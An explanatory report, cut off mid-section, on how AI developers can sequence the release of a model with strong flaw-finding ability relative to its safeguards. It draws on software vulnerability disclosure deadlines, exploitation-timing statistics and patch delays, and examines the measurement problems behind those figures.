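# Sequencing AI capability releases and safeguards: what the gaps between disclosure, exploit and patch show

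## What is the interval between a new capability and its safeguard?

A new, more capable AI model may be able to do something dangerous before anyone has working protection against its misuse. The best-documented case is finding and exploiting flaws in software. The exposure interval is the time during which someone has such an ability but the protection against it is not yet in place. Developers can change its length by choosing who gets the model first, how long everyone else waits, and which safeguards must work before release.

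Software security has had a similar interval for decades. Someone finds a flaw in a program, the program's maker writes a fix, and users eventually install it. Attackers may learn of the flaw at any point in this process. Some of these steps leave dated public records, so researchers can measure how long they take, which is much harder for AI capabilities. The two subjects overlapped in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to about 50 partner organisations while withholding it from the public.

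### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. Exploitation means using an exploit against real systems without their owners' permission.

This example uses an invented flaw in an invented file-transfer server, which hospitals and law firms use to send large documents. A programmer forgot to check the length of file names, so a stranger who sends a long enough name can run commands on the server. The days below are counted from when the flaw is reported to the vendor, the company that makes the server.

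| Event | Day |
|---|---|
| A programmer introduces the flaw | four years earlier |
| A researcher discovers it | −3 |
| The researcher reports it to the vendor | 0 |
| The vendor releases a fix (a patch) | 60 |
| The researcher publishes the details (disclosure) | 90 |
| Someone else publishes a working exploit | 94 |
| An attacker first uses it on a real server | 97 |
| One hospital installs the fix | 130 |

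Three intervals on this timeline matter most. Disclosure to attack is 7 days. Disclosure to fix is −30 days because the vendor released the fix 30 days before the flaw was disclosed; a positive number would have meant that the public knew of the flaw before anyone could fix it. Fix to installation is 70 days at this hospital, and attackers were already using the flaw for the last 33 of them. A law firm that installed the fix on day 61 of the timeline did so before the attacks began. Each machine has its own installation date, so a single fix has thousands of them.

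The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation. Willis (2025), writing for Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, described an earlier delay that the usual definition misses and called it the upstream patch gap. The maker of a component, such as a phone chip's driver, may have a fix ready, but users cannot install it until the companies that build the component into their products pass it on.

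Time to exploit is the number of days from a reference date to the first known exploitation, and the choice of reference date can make it positive or negative. Suppose an attacker had found the flaw by comparing the fixed server program with the old one, and had exploited it on day 62. Time to exploit would be 2 days counted from the fix and −28 days counted from disclosure. Anyone who combines figures from sources that use different reference dates will get meaningless results.

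The term zero-day has the same ambiguity. Broadly, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before disclosure or before a fix exists, and an n-day is one they use afterwards. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines a zero-day as a flaw with no publicly released fix, and traces the term to the number of days the vendor has known about it. Other counts use disclosure as the dividing line. The day-62 attack is an n-day by RAND's test and a zero-day by the disclosure test. Averaging the two groups together can also mislead, because one flaw attacked 30 days before the dividing line and another attacked 30 days after it give a mean of zero, which describes neither.

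Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2020) studied 473 flaws with known exploitation and found that only 16% followed the most common sequence of events. For more than half of the 473, exploit code already existed when the flaw appeared on the public list, but over 80% received a patch at the same time as publication.

Much of the timeline is also missing from public records. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to date each step for 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, using only open, machine-readable records. They could date disclosure for 98% of the flaws and a patch for 15.7%, but found no dated reports to vendors. Nobody publishes when a programmer introduced a flaw, and the date each organisation installed the patch is private.

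Most of the public data is in CVEs, the public identifiers of disclosed flaws, and KEV catalogs, which list flaws known to have been exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps one KEV catalog and the firm VulnCheck keeps another. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw enters its catalog only if it has a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear action users can take to address it. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning and proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an exploit, do not count.

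The date on a KEV entry is usually the day the flaw was listed, which may be long after the first attack. CISA listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, the day its catalog launched. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 1,041 flaws in their dataset whose earliest exploitation date was the day of a similar bulk listing or import.

### Why keep a flaw secret, and for how long?

The researcher in the example could have published everything on day −3. CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated the handling of flaws since 1988, calls this full disclosure in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, which also describes several alternatives, including never publishing. CERT/CC favours coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and agrees with them on a date to inform the public. The public announcement usually leaves out some technical details to slow down anyone building an exploit.

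The case for initial secrecy is that defenders have more work to do than attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares the steps each side must take. Both have to discover the flaw, but an attacker then has to build an exploit and strike, while a defender has to build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both start on the same day and work at the same speed, the attacker finishes first, so secrecy helps by letting the defender start earlier.

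Secrecy should sometimes end before the vendor is ready, mostly because vendors who face no deadline tend to be slow. Project Zero (2019) reports that its researchers had let vendors set the timetable for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months while some never came. The team then adopted a 90-day deadline, which became the industry's convention. By July 2025 it had handled 2,131 flaws under that deadline and disclosed only 95 of them without a patch. That is a good record, but it may slightly overstate the deadline's effect, since the team acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of other people's. Economic models of disclosure also tend to favour a deadline over immediate publication or permanent secrecy.

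The 2021 version of the rule was "90 + 30". A vendor had 90 days to produce a fix, and if it met that deadline, the details stayed private for 30 days after the fix so that users could install it. A flaw fixed on day 60 would therefore become public on day 90. For flaws already under attack, the deadline was seven days.

According to Landolt and colleagues, this arrangement protects people only if attackers do not already know the flaw, patching is faster than independent rediscovery, and turning a released patch into an exploit takes long enough for users to update. AI models that find flaws cheaply and read patches quickly make all three conditions harder to meet. In November 2026, two prominent finders of flaws changed their rules within days of each other.

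Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would drop the extra 30 days because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The team now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The reduction is gradual because vendors objected that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster.

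Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) goes further, setting a disclosure window of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, for anything the company reports from January 2027 onward. Anthropic argues that the 90-day window was based on fixes being made at human speed and two people being unlikely to find the same flaw, and that neither assumption still holds. The policy makes exceptions for flaws that nobody can fix in a month, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many products share.

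Under a 30-day rule, the details in the invented case would come out on day 30. If the fix still arrived on day 60, the interval from disclosure to fix would go from −30 to +30 days, and the vendor's customers would be worse off. The new deadlines are a bet that the vendor will speed up, and that an attacker may well have found the flaw by day 30 anyway.

### The same line for an AI model

An AI model's dangerous ability has a comparable set of dates.

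The laboratory date is when the ability first appears in the model at the company that trained it. The company may not notice the ability until it tests for it, much as the file-name flaw was in the server for four years before anyone looked.

The access date is when outsiders can use the capability. This too can be several dates, because a developer can stage a release, giving the model to some users before others or giving different users different versions. The developer doesn't always choose the date. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

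The safeguard date is the date when protections against misuse work well enough to rely on. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for Mythos-class models. Mythos Preview then had a laboratory date and an access date for partners, but no safeguard date.

The adaptation date is when the rest of society can cope with the ability being widespread. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available for this an adaptation buffer. It runs from when we know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI to when they can do it. The buffer closes because a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, however expensive it was at first. Toner suggests that developers can lengthen it by delaying widespread access, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting the ability earlier, so that the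 buffer opens before the laboratory date. She acknowledges that it may still be too short.

For cyber abilities the parallel is close, because the model acts on the same flaws and patches that security researchers already count. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to recognise a bank's website. Like any other flaw, it then got a CVE number and a patch, and every device that uses the library has its own patch gap. Measurements of how long people take to install fixes therefore apply to it directly.

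In other respects, safeguards on a model are only loosely comparable to software patches. A patch fixes one flaw, but a model that can find flaws can keep finding new ones. Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks. There is therefore no single date on which a vendor fixes the problem. Restricting the capability also takes it away from everyone the restriction covers, including defenders, whereas a patch takes nothing away from honest users.

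Recall is the other weak point. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add protections later, whereas the vendor of the file-transfer server has to wait for customers to update. But a developer can't add protections to copies of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with the parameters can strip out many safeguards cheaply. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep their copies.

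### Safeguards on the model and safeguards in the world

There are two kinds of safeguard. The first restricts how people can use the model. For example, a misuse classifier is a separate program that monitors a model's traffic and blocks or reroutes dangerous requests, while vetted access limits a capability to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The second kind protects the people and systems that might be attacked, and includes patched servers, working backups and staff who recognise fraudulent emails.

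Bernardi and colleagues place capability-modifying interventions and adaptation along a causal chain in which somebody develops an ability, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, the use succeeds, and damage follows. Capability-modifying interventions act on development and spread. Adaptation acts on the later steps and takes the spread of the ability as given. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. A filter on the model may stop it from writing the emails, while anti-phishing training makes the emails less likely to work, whichever model wrote them.

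A classifier closes the interval between people getting access to a particular model and protection against misuse of that model. The developer can reduce this interval to zero by delaying release until the classifier works. A patch closes the interval between attackers gaining a capability from any source and a given system being able to withstand attacks that use it.

Suppose a developer's classifier blocks every request for help attacking the hospital's unpatched server. The hospital is safe from that model. Six months later, another company publishes an open-weight model of similar skill. The flaw no longer matters if the hospital has installed the fix by then, but otherwise the hospital is as exposed as it would have been without the classifier. The classifier was useful in either case because it gave the hospital time, but its value depended on whether the hospital used that time to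 install the fix.

### The ordering question

The large AI developers have safety frameworks that say when a model is too dangerous to deploy without further safeguards. Landolt and colleagues observe that these frameworks determine whether to deploy a model, but not how to release one that passes the test and is still dangerous in the wrong hands. For such models, they argue for adjusting the order in which people get access.

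Let D be the date on which defenders get a new capability, A the date on which attackers get it, and W the date on which a particular system has working protection. The defenders' head start is A − D, and the system is exposed for W − A, or not at all if W comes first. Defender-first access is a staged release in which the people who protect systems get the model before the public. It eliminates the system's exposure only if the head start is at least as long as W − D, the time it takes to find the flaw, fix it and install the fix.

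The developer controls D but only partly controls A, because A is the earliest of three dates: the developer's own general release, if the model's safeguards fail; a theft or leak; and the arrival of a comparable model from someone else without adequate safeguards. W varies by system and depends mostly on people who have never dealt with the developer. Waiting also keeps the model from everyone outside the first group, including most of the world's defenders.

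If a developer intends to eventually release a model with a dangerous ability, in what order and how far apart should four steps come? The steps are giving defenders access, getting safeguards on the model working, installing fixes in the world, and opening general access. The aim is to minimize the total of the harm done during the exposure interval and the losses from delay.

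## How soon after disclosure are software flaws attacked?

The time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack on it is the time defenders have to install a fix. Several security companies publish estimates of this time, and the best-known ones have fallen from months to days and then below zero. The estimates use different lists of flaws and measure between different dates, so they can't be plotted as a single series.

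### Four series

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, calculates the mean number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack for flaws that attackers have used, with figures going back to 2018. *Time-To-Exploit* gives means of 63 days for 2018–2019 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) reports 32 days for 2021–2022 and 5 days for 2023. The mean for 2024 was −1 day, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025. The samples are small, with 246 flaws for 2021 and 2022 together and 138 for 2023.

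*Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, measures the time from a severe flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's KEV catalog. It covers only flaws that score at least 7 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's usual severity scale. The median time fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. But both figures would also fall if CISA's staff listed flaws faster and attackers' behavior stayed the same.

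VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers the 495 flaws added to the company's own, larger catalog in the first half of that year, and measures the delay from CVE publication to the earliest evidence of exploitation. Attackers had used 23.4% of them on or before the day of publication, down from 28.9% in 2025. Yet the median delay also fell, from 120 days to 80. Both can be true because the median is the delay for the flaw in the middle of the ranking, so its fall doesn't show whether attacks in the first few days became more or less common.

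The steepest decline is on the Zero Day Clock, a website that Resilient Cyber credits to Sergej Epp, head of security at Sysdig. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* takes flaws from the CISA and VulnCheck catalogs, groups them by the year in their CVE number, and counts the days from their publication in the US National Vulnerability Database. The median is 771 days for 2018, 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and 0 for 2025.

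| Series | Flaws counted | Starts at | Stops at | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, in Kutscher | attacked flaws that Mandiant tracks | patch | first known attack | mean 63 days (2018–19) to −7 (2025, estimate) |
| Rapid7 | severe, newly published flaws | publication | CISA listing | median 8.5 days (2024) to 5.0 (2025) |
| VulnCheck | flaws added to its catalog in the period | CVE publication | earliest evidence of exploitation | median 120 days (2025) to 80 (first half of 2026) |
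| Zero Day Clock | attacked flaws, by year of CVE number | database publication | earliest catalog date, or exploit code for some older flaws | median 771 days (2018) to 0 (2025) |

### How an average falls below zero

An attack that comes before the patch has a negative delay, and enough of these will pull the mean below zero. The sign of the mean is a poor guide to whether attacks usually come before or after the patch, so a mean of −7 days doesn't establish that attackers now usually strike a week before it. In Mandiant's 2023 data, the mean was plus 5 days even though attackers used 97 of the 138 flaws before a patch existed.

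The mean can also fall without attackers getting faster. Suppose they always use zero-days 30 days before the patch and n-days 40 days after it. Zero-days made up about 62% of Mandiant's flaws for 2021–2022, which would give a mean of −3.4 days. In 2023 they made up 70%, which would give −9 days. Only the mix changed, and it depends partly on how well defenders detect zero-days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that detection has been improving, so some of the apparent rise in the zero-day share may be attacks that would have gone unnoticed in earlier years.

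For a zero-day, a more negative number means that attackers had the flaw for longer before the patch, which may reflect a slow vendor or a well-hidden campaign. In a 2012 study summarised by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, Bilge and Dumitraş searched telemetry from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months and averaged 312 days. Adding one 312-day campaign to Mandiant's 138 flaws would lower the mean by more than two days.

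The same study found that the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000 once the flaws became public. Mandiant's series records only the first known attack, so it counts a spy's attack on one ministry the same as a criminal gang's attack on every server it can find. For most users, the dangerous period may begin at disclosure, even when the recorded delay is negative.

Very late attacks, by contrast, raise the mean. Mandiant's 2023 mean of 5 days excludes 15 flaws with unusually long delays, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. Including them raises it to 47 days. The fall from 32 days to 5 is therefore only meaningful if Mandiant treated outliers the same way in earlier years.

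A few very long delays raise the mean much more than the median, so the two can be far apart. Householder and colleagues (2020), whose work Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also summarise, found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 CVEs. The median time until someone published the code was 2 days, and the mean was 91 days, though a published exploit may never be used in an attack. The delays for VulnCheck's 495 flaws are similarly skewed. Its report groups the flaws by range of delay. Even if every flaw had the shortest delay in its range, and attacks before publication counted as zero, the mean would be about 270 days, compared with a median of 80. The 55 flaws with delays of more than four years account for most of that mean.

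A median can stay the same while the extremes change a great deal. The extremes matter to defenders because the first tenth of attacks determines how fast they need to respond, and the last tenth determines how long an unpatched machine stays worth attacking. The share of flaws attacked within a fixed number of days is usually more useful than the mean or the median.

### Only one or two flaws in a hundred

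All four series cover only attacked flaws, but as far as anyone knows, most flaws are never attacked. VulnCheck's catalog grew by 1.4 flaws for every 100 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7 in the second half of 2023. The Zero Day Clock puts the exploited share at roughly 1.5%, and Rapid7 puts it at 0.8% for severe flaws published in 2025. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also finds that exploitation is concentrated in a small subset of CVEs.

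People often repeat these figures without saying that they cover only flaws with known exploitation. For example, algeriatech.news credits *M-Trends 2026* with the finding that 28.3% of CVEs are exploited within 24 hours of disclosure. That is close to the share VulnCheck found among flaws with known exploitation in 2025. VulnCheck's ratio implies roughly 35,000 new CVEs in the first half of 2026. If 28% of them had been attacked within a day, there would have been about 10,000 such flaws. VulnCheck counted 116 that attackers used on or before the day of publication, or about one for every 300 new CVEs.

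A figure from the security company CrowdStrike was also misreported in November 2026. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that attackers struck within 48 hours in 91% of the cases where exploit code was public and CrowdStrike had observed exploitation. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, applies the 91% to all flaws with public exploit code, including those with no observed exploitation. The difference is large, because Mandiant knew of no attacks on 72% of the flaws from 2023 that had public exploit code.

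A defender needs to know how likely a given flaw is to be attacked and how soon an attack would come. The likelihood is low and, on VulnCheck's figures, has been falling, but the attacks that do happen often come soon after disclosure. Together, these findings are much less alarming than the headlines, but they don't justify waiting to patch, because nobody knows on publication day exactly which flaws will be attacked.

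Which flaws are listed as exploited also depends on who is tracking them. In March 2026, according to jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), the commercial database VulnDB held 6,810 flaws with known exploitation, VulnCheck's catalog 4,621 and CISA's 1,536. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded attacks on 61 flaws, of which CISA had listed only 12. A series that uses the CISA listing as its endpoint, as Rapid7's does, would miss the other 49.

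New data sources also change the results. VulnCheck links the rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 to companies that began assigning CVE numbers to WordPress plugin flaws on a large scale. CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from about 500,000 servers, became one of VulnCheck's main sources during 2025. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited CVEs and finds that attackers targeted 36% of them within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and another 22% within 30 days. The total for the first month is 85%, compared with VulnCheck's figure of 39% for the first half of 2026. The difference is probably partly because CrowdSec sends its servers detection rules for new CVEs and so detects the first attempts, whereas VulnCheck's list includes old flaws for which evidence of attacks has only just surfaced.

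### Recent flaws have had less time to attract late attacks

The Zero Day Clock has another problem, which statisticians call truncation. Suppose 1,000 flaws are published on the same day, and attackers eventually use them all after delays spread evenly over 1,000 days. A researcher who checks after 100 days will find attacks on about 100 of them, with a median delay of 50 days. After 1,000 days, the median will be 500. A chart comparing an old group of such flaws with one published 100 days ago would therefore show the median falling from 500 days to 50, even though the attackers behaved identically.

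Truncation also inflates the share of immediate attacks. If attackers use 100 flaws on the day of publication and one more flaw each day after that, the first 100 make up half of all attacked flaws after 100 days but 9% after 1,000 days.

The Clock's figures come from an audit on 11 May 2026. This table's last column shows the longest delay anyone could have recorded by then for a flaw from each year.

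| Year in CVE number | Attacked flaws | Median delay (days) | Attacked on or before publication | Longest possible delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% | 3,052 |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 23% | 2,322 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 34% | 1,591 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% | 1,226 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% | 861 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 54% | 495 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0.0 | 68% | 130 |

Too little time had passed for a flaw disclosed in 2026 to show a delay of 771 days, or even 131, so the 2026 row is almost worthless as evidence of a trend. The 2025 median may well rise as later attacks are recorded.

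Truncation can't explain the whole trend, though. The Clock records about 52 flaws from 2018 that attackers exploited on or before publication, and about 261 from 2025. Waiting longer adds later attacks without reducing these counts. For 2025's share of early attacks to fall from 54% to 2018's 19%, attackers would have to exploit about 890 more flaws from 2025, but the largest total for any year on the Clock so far is 620.

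So either there are more early attacks, or people have become better at recording them. The second explanation is strong for the early years. CISA's catalog opened in November 2021, so a flaw published in 2018 whose only exploitation date is its CISA listing will show a delay of at least 1,038 days, even if it was attacked the day it was published. For some flaws published before 2022, Zero Day Clock instead uses the date exploit code appeared. That helps, but the older rows then partly measure the appearance of exploit code rather than attacks. The site's definitions also differ. Its "About" page counts to the first working exploit, while its methodology page requires confirmed attacks. The median for 2021 was 84 days in an earlier version of the data and is now 68.

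CVE publication dates can also distort the measured delay. jericho.blog points out that a CVE record doesn't show when a flaw first became public and sometimes appears much later. If a vendor announces a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Friday and the CVE record appears the following Monday, the delay comes out as −3 days. The Clock then counts the flaw as a zero-day, although defenders had four days' warning. The blog reports that the Clock showed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB had 89. That gap is too big to ignore, although the lower number isn't necessarily right. The blog's writer works on VulnDB, a paid rival to the Clock's free sources, and gets the launch date of CISA's catalog wrong by almost a year.

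In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) tried to check the trend against the European Union's vulnerability database, measuring the time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the catalog of exploited flaws. The median fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023. This is nearly the same evidence counted twice, because 1,628 of the 1,632 European records also appear in CISA's catalog. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company sells AI security tools, accepts that the result shows only that the trend holds under a different dating rule. In both versions, recent flaws have also had less time to be exploited.

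The cleanest way to correct for truncation is to give every group of flaws the same window. VulnCheck does this by counting how many flaws enter its catalog of exploited flaws within 31 days of publication. The count was about 200 for the first half of 2026, compared with 196 and 194 for the comparable groups in 2024 and 2025. By this measure, early exploitation has been flat for two years, even though the number of published CVEs grew sharply over the same period, by 45% in the latest half-year alone.

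VulnCheck's own median of 80 days avoids truncation in a different way. It groups flaws by when they entered the catalog, so it includes delays of any length. But it also depends on the number of new flaws. If attackers exploit the same share of new flaws and the same share of two-year-old flaws as before, but the number of new flaws rises by 45%, the attacked flaws will be newer on average. This may explain some of the fall from 120 days to 80.

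### What open records can actually date

In a November 2026 study, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined how long people have to wait for a fix when attackers are already using the flaw. For each of 3,758 exploited flaws, they took the earliest dated evidence of each event, such as an attack or a patch. They also tracked how precise the dates were. Where the records showed only that an attack and a patch happened on the same day, they left the order open.

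Only 590 flaws, the 15.7% with a dated patch, had dates for both exploitation and a patch. Of these, 135 were among the 1,041 flaws whose exploitation date only reflects a catalog's backlog, and the order of events was unknown for another 89. Among the remaining 366, evidence of a patch came first for 307 and evidence of exploitation came first for 59. For those 59, evidence of a patch followed after a median of 7.6 days. It came within a week for 27 of them and within 30 days for 49, but took 489 days for one.

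The one-week figure is an unreliable measure of how long vendors take to fix flaws under attack. For 50 of the 59 flaws, the interval starts on the day a catalog listed the flaw, and attackers had been using it for some unknown time before that. For 42 of them, it ends with a fix from Red Hat, which distributes other people's software and may have shipped the fix well after the original programmers finished it. A late start date shortens the measured interval and a late end date lengthens it, so the figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the real exposure. Only five of the 59 intervals start from a direct observation of an attack. Their median is 22.7 days, which is longer, as one would expect if catalogs lag behind attacks, but five flaws are too few to support a conclusion.

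The other 307 flaws have a median gap of 188 days, mostly because catalogs list old flaws long after the patch, so they don't show that patches usually come before attacks either. Across the dataset, 2,401 of the 3,756 usable exploitation dates are catalog listings. Another 875 are first sightings by decoy servers or similar sensors, and 343 are Telegram posts that a language model classified as reports of exploitation. The study did not measure the model's accuracy.

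The study also found evidence of exploitation after disclosure for 2,389 flaws, with a median delay of 298 days, and before disclosure for only 69 (3%). These counts cover only flaws where the order was clear and the date was not a backlog date. The Zero Day Clock's figure for 2025 is 54% on or before publication. The figures differ partly because the Clock's includes same-day cases and covers a single recent year. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the two sources date events. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy use the earliest disclosure they can find and mostly have late exploitation dates, which lengthens the delay, while late CVE records can shorten the Clock's. The true figure for recent flaws is presumably between the two, and public data can't narrow the range much further.

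The most useful part of the paper may be its account of its own mistakes. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first run, on 28 October, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone had published exploit code, because one collecting program had mislabelled them. Correcting the labels cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86, and the median wait for a patch from 39.5 days to 10.6. They also found that one catalog had filled in 11% of its listing dates with the time of the CVE's publication. Keeping those dates would have raised the count of flaws attacked before disclosure from 69 to 157, and most of the added flaws would have appeared to be attacked only a fraction of a second early. They could find these errors because they had recorded the origin of every date. The Clock explains how to rebuild its yearly totals from public data, but anyone who does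 so will also reproduce any errors in the dates.

### Which trends survive

When attackers exploit a newly published flaw, they often start within days. Sources using different methods support this. Rapid7 found a median of 5 days from publication to a CISA listing, and 63% of the first attacks seen by CrowdSec's servers came within a week of publication. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports a similar share from Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. These figures probably overrepresent fast attacks, but the error would have to be large for the typical delay to be months.

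A substantial minority of attacked flaws are exploited on or before the day they are published. VulnCheck's figure of 23% to 29% is the most reasonable estimate for 2025 and 2026, although late CVE records may inflate it. Mandiant's figure of 70% for 2023 is measured from the patch date and based on a much smaller list of flaws. Installing patches faster can't prevent attacks that come before the patch, so defenders need other protections against them.

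The time between disclosure and first attack has probably fallen since 2018. The Clock's count of early attacks has risen, and Mandiant's record of n-days, which doesn't depend on how many zero-days anyone detects, also shows a decline. In earlier years, attackers first used at least a quarter of those n-days more than six months after disclosure. In 2023 that was true of only 2 out of 41, and more than half were attacked within a month. The size of the decline is less clear. Much of the drop from 771 days to 0 comes from missing records for the early years and from recent flaws not yet having had time to be attacked late, so the figures are no basis for planning.

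Evidence of further acceleration since 2024 is mixed. Rapid7 counted 146 newly published severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports an average delay of three days or less for the third quarter of 2026. VulnCheck's count for the first month after publication has not changed, but its data end in June 2026, too early to show much effect from the newest AI models. Those models also can't have caused most of the earlier decline in the delay because, as Mayoral-Vilches notes, it happened before AI agents were capable of this kind of work.

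Attackers also exploit old flaws. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, 30% had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of an attack. A late fix can therefore still prevent a break-in. This matters because organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws known to be exploited, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

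## How long do systems stay open before a fix is installed?

Before a fix protects a machine, the software's maker has to write it, a distributor may have to build it into another product, and the organisation that runs the software has to test and install it. Different people do these jobs and keep different records, so each delay has to be measured separately. Together, the delays make up most of W − D, the time from when defenders get a new ability to when a given system is protected against it.

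### Writing the fix

Vendors write most fixes in private, before any known attack. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days for this. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Because the median stayed just under the limit, the data suggest that vendors work to the deadline. Fixes can take less time. The median for outside reports to Google's Chrome browser team was 36 to 45 days in 2026, and 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder.

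Vendors release patches faster when attackers already know about a flaw. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) found that such flaws took a median of 9 days and a mean of 34.2 days to patch. About a quarter took more than 30 days, and the longest took 834.

These numbers are shaky, partly because the paper doesn't clearly define when the wait starts. It also reports that 47.7% of the flaws got a patch within 7 days but gives the count as 63 out of 344, which is 18%. The percentage is more likely to be right, since half the flaws had a patch by day 9. In a second list, maintained by the company Cybersecurity Help, 71.3% of attacked flaws got a patch on the same day. Differences in which flaws the lists include can't explain the whole discrepancy, because most of the 380 flaws on Project Zero's list, apparently the source of the 9-day median, are also on the second list. The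 second list probably often measures the wait from the public announcement, which may come at the same time as the patch. The 7.6 days that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy measured is close to 9, but the start and end dates of that interval are both unreliable. A week or two is a reasonable guess for the typical attacked flaw, with a large minority waiting over a month.

Getting the patch right takes most of the time. *Talos* (2017), a paper on emergency workarounds, used bug reports to divide the delay into triage, construction and testing. For the eight flaws whose patches took more than a day to create, construction took 89% of the time. Nine flaws needed two to six attempts. Developers of the file server ProFTPD made five attempts at one patch, the last 96 days after the first. The sample is tiny, but a larger study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not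 completely remove the flaw.

Some reports never lead to a fix, and this seems to depend partly on how they are submitted. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that send maintainers a small number of carefully checked reports with programmes that send them in bulk. Maintainers fixed 82 of the 87 flaws reported by Google's AI agent Big Sleep, but only 130 of 1,060 from XBOW, a company whose AI system submitted its findings through a bug-bounty site. Across all the programmes, fix rates ranged from 58% to 94% for checked reports and from 5% to 26% for bulk ones. The programmes chose different targets and reported flaws of different severity and age, so the method of reporting can't explain the whole difference. Still, maintainers' time is clearly limited. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes to backlogs the closure of two bug-report programmes, including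 the one for the widely used download tool cURL.

Open-source projects can also be slow to fix a flaw after it becomes public. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) summarises a study of 1,396 reports about flaws in Python packages. About 41% of the flaws were fixed only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months.

### Passing it on

The next delay is the upstream patch gap, the time other companies take to pass on a finished fix. For example, Red Hat's customers get open-source components as part of its version of Linux, so they normally wait for Red Hat to release a package with the fix.

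Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data give a rough idea of this delay. For the 365 flaws whose first recorded fix came after disclosure, the median wait was 13.3 days. For another 147, the fix and disclosure had the same timestamp. But 323 of the study's 590 patch dates came from Red Hat, so the 13.3 days include time spent packaging fixes as well as writing them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also examined one record separately. Its listed patch was a source code change that no release yet contained, so anyone, including attackers, could read the fix before ordinary users could install it.

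Products that share code face a similar delay, even without a formal distributor. In a study that *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* also summarises, Nappa and colleagues found gaps of up to 118 days between their patch releases, with a median of 11 days. Attackers can learn about the flaw from the first product's patch while the other products are still vulnerable.

### Installing it

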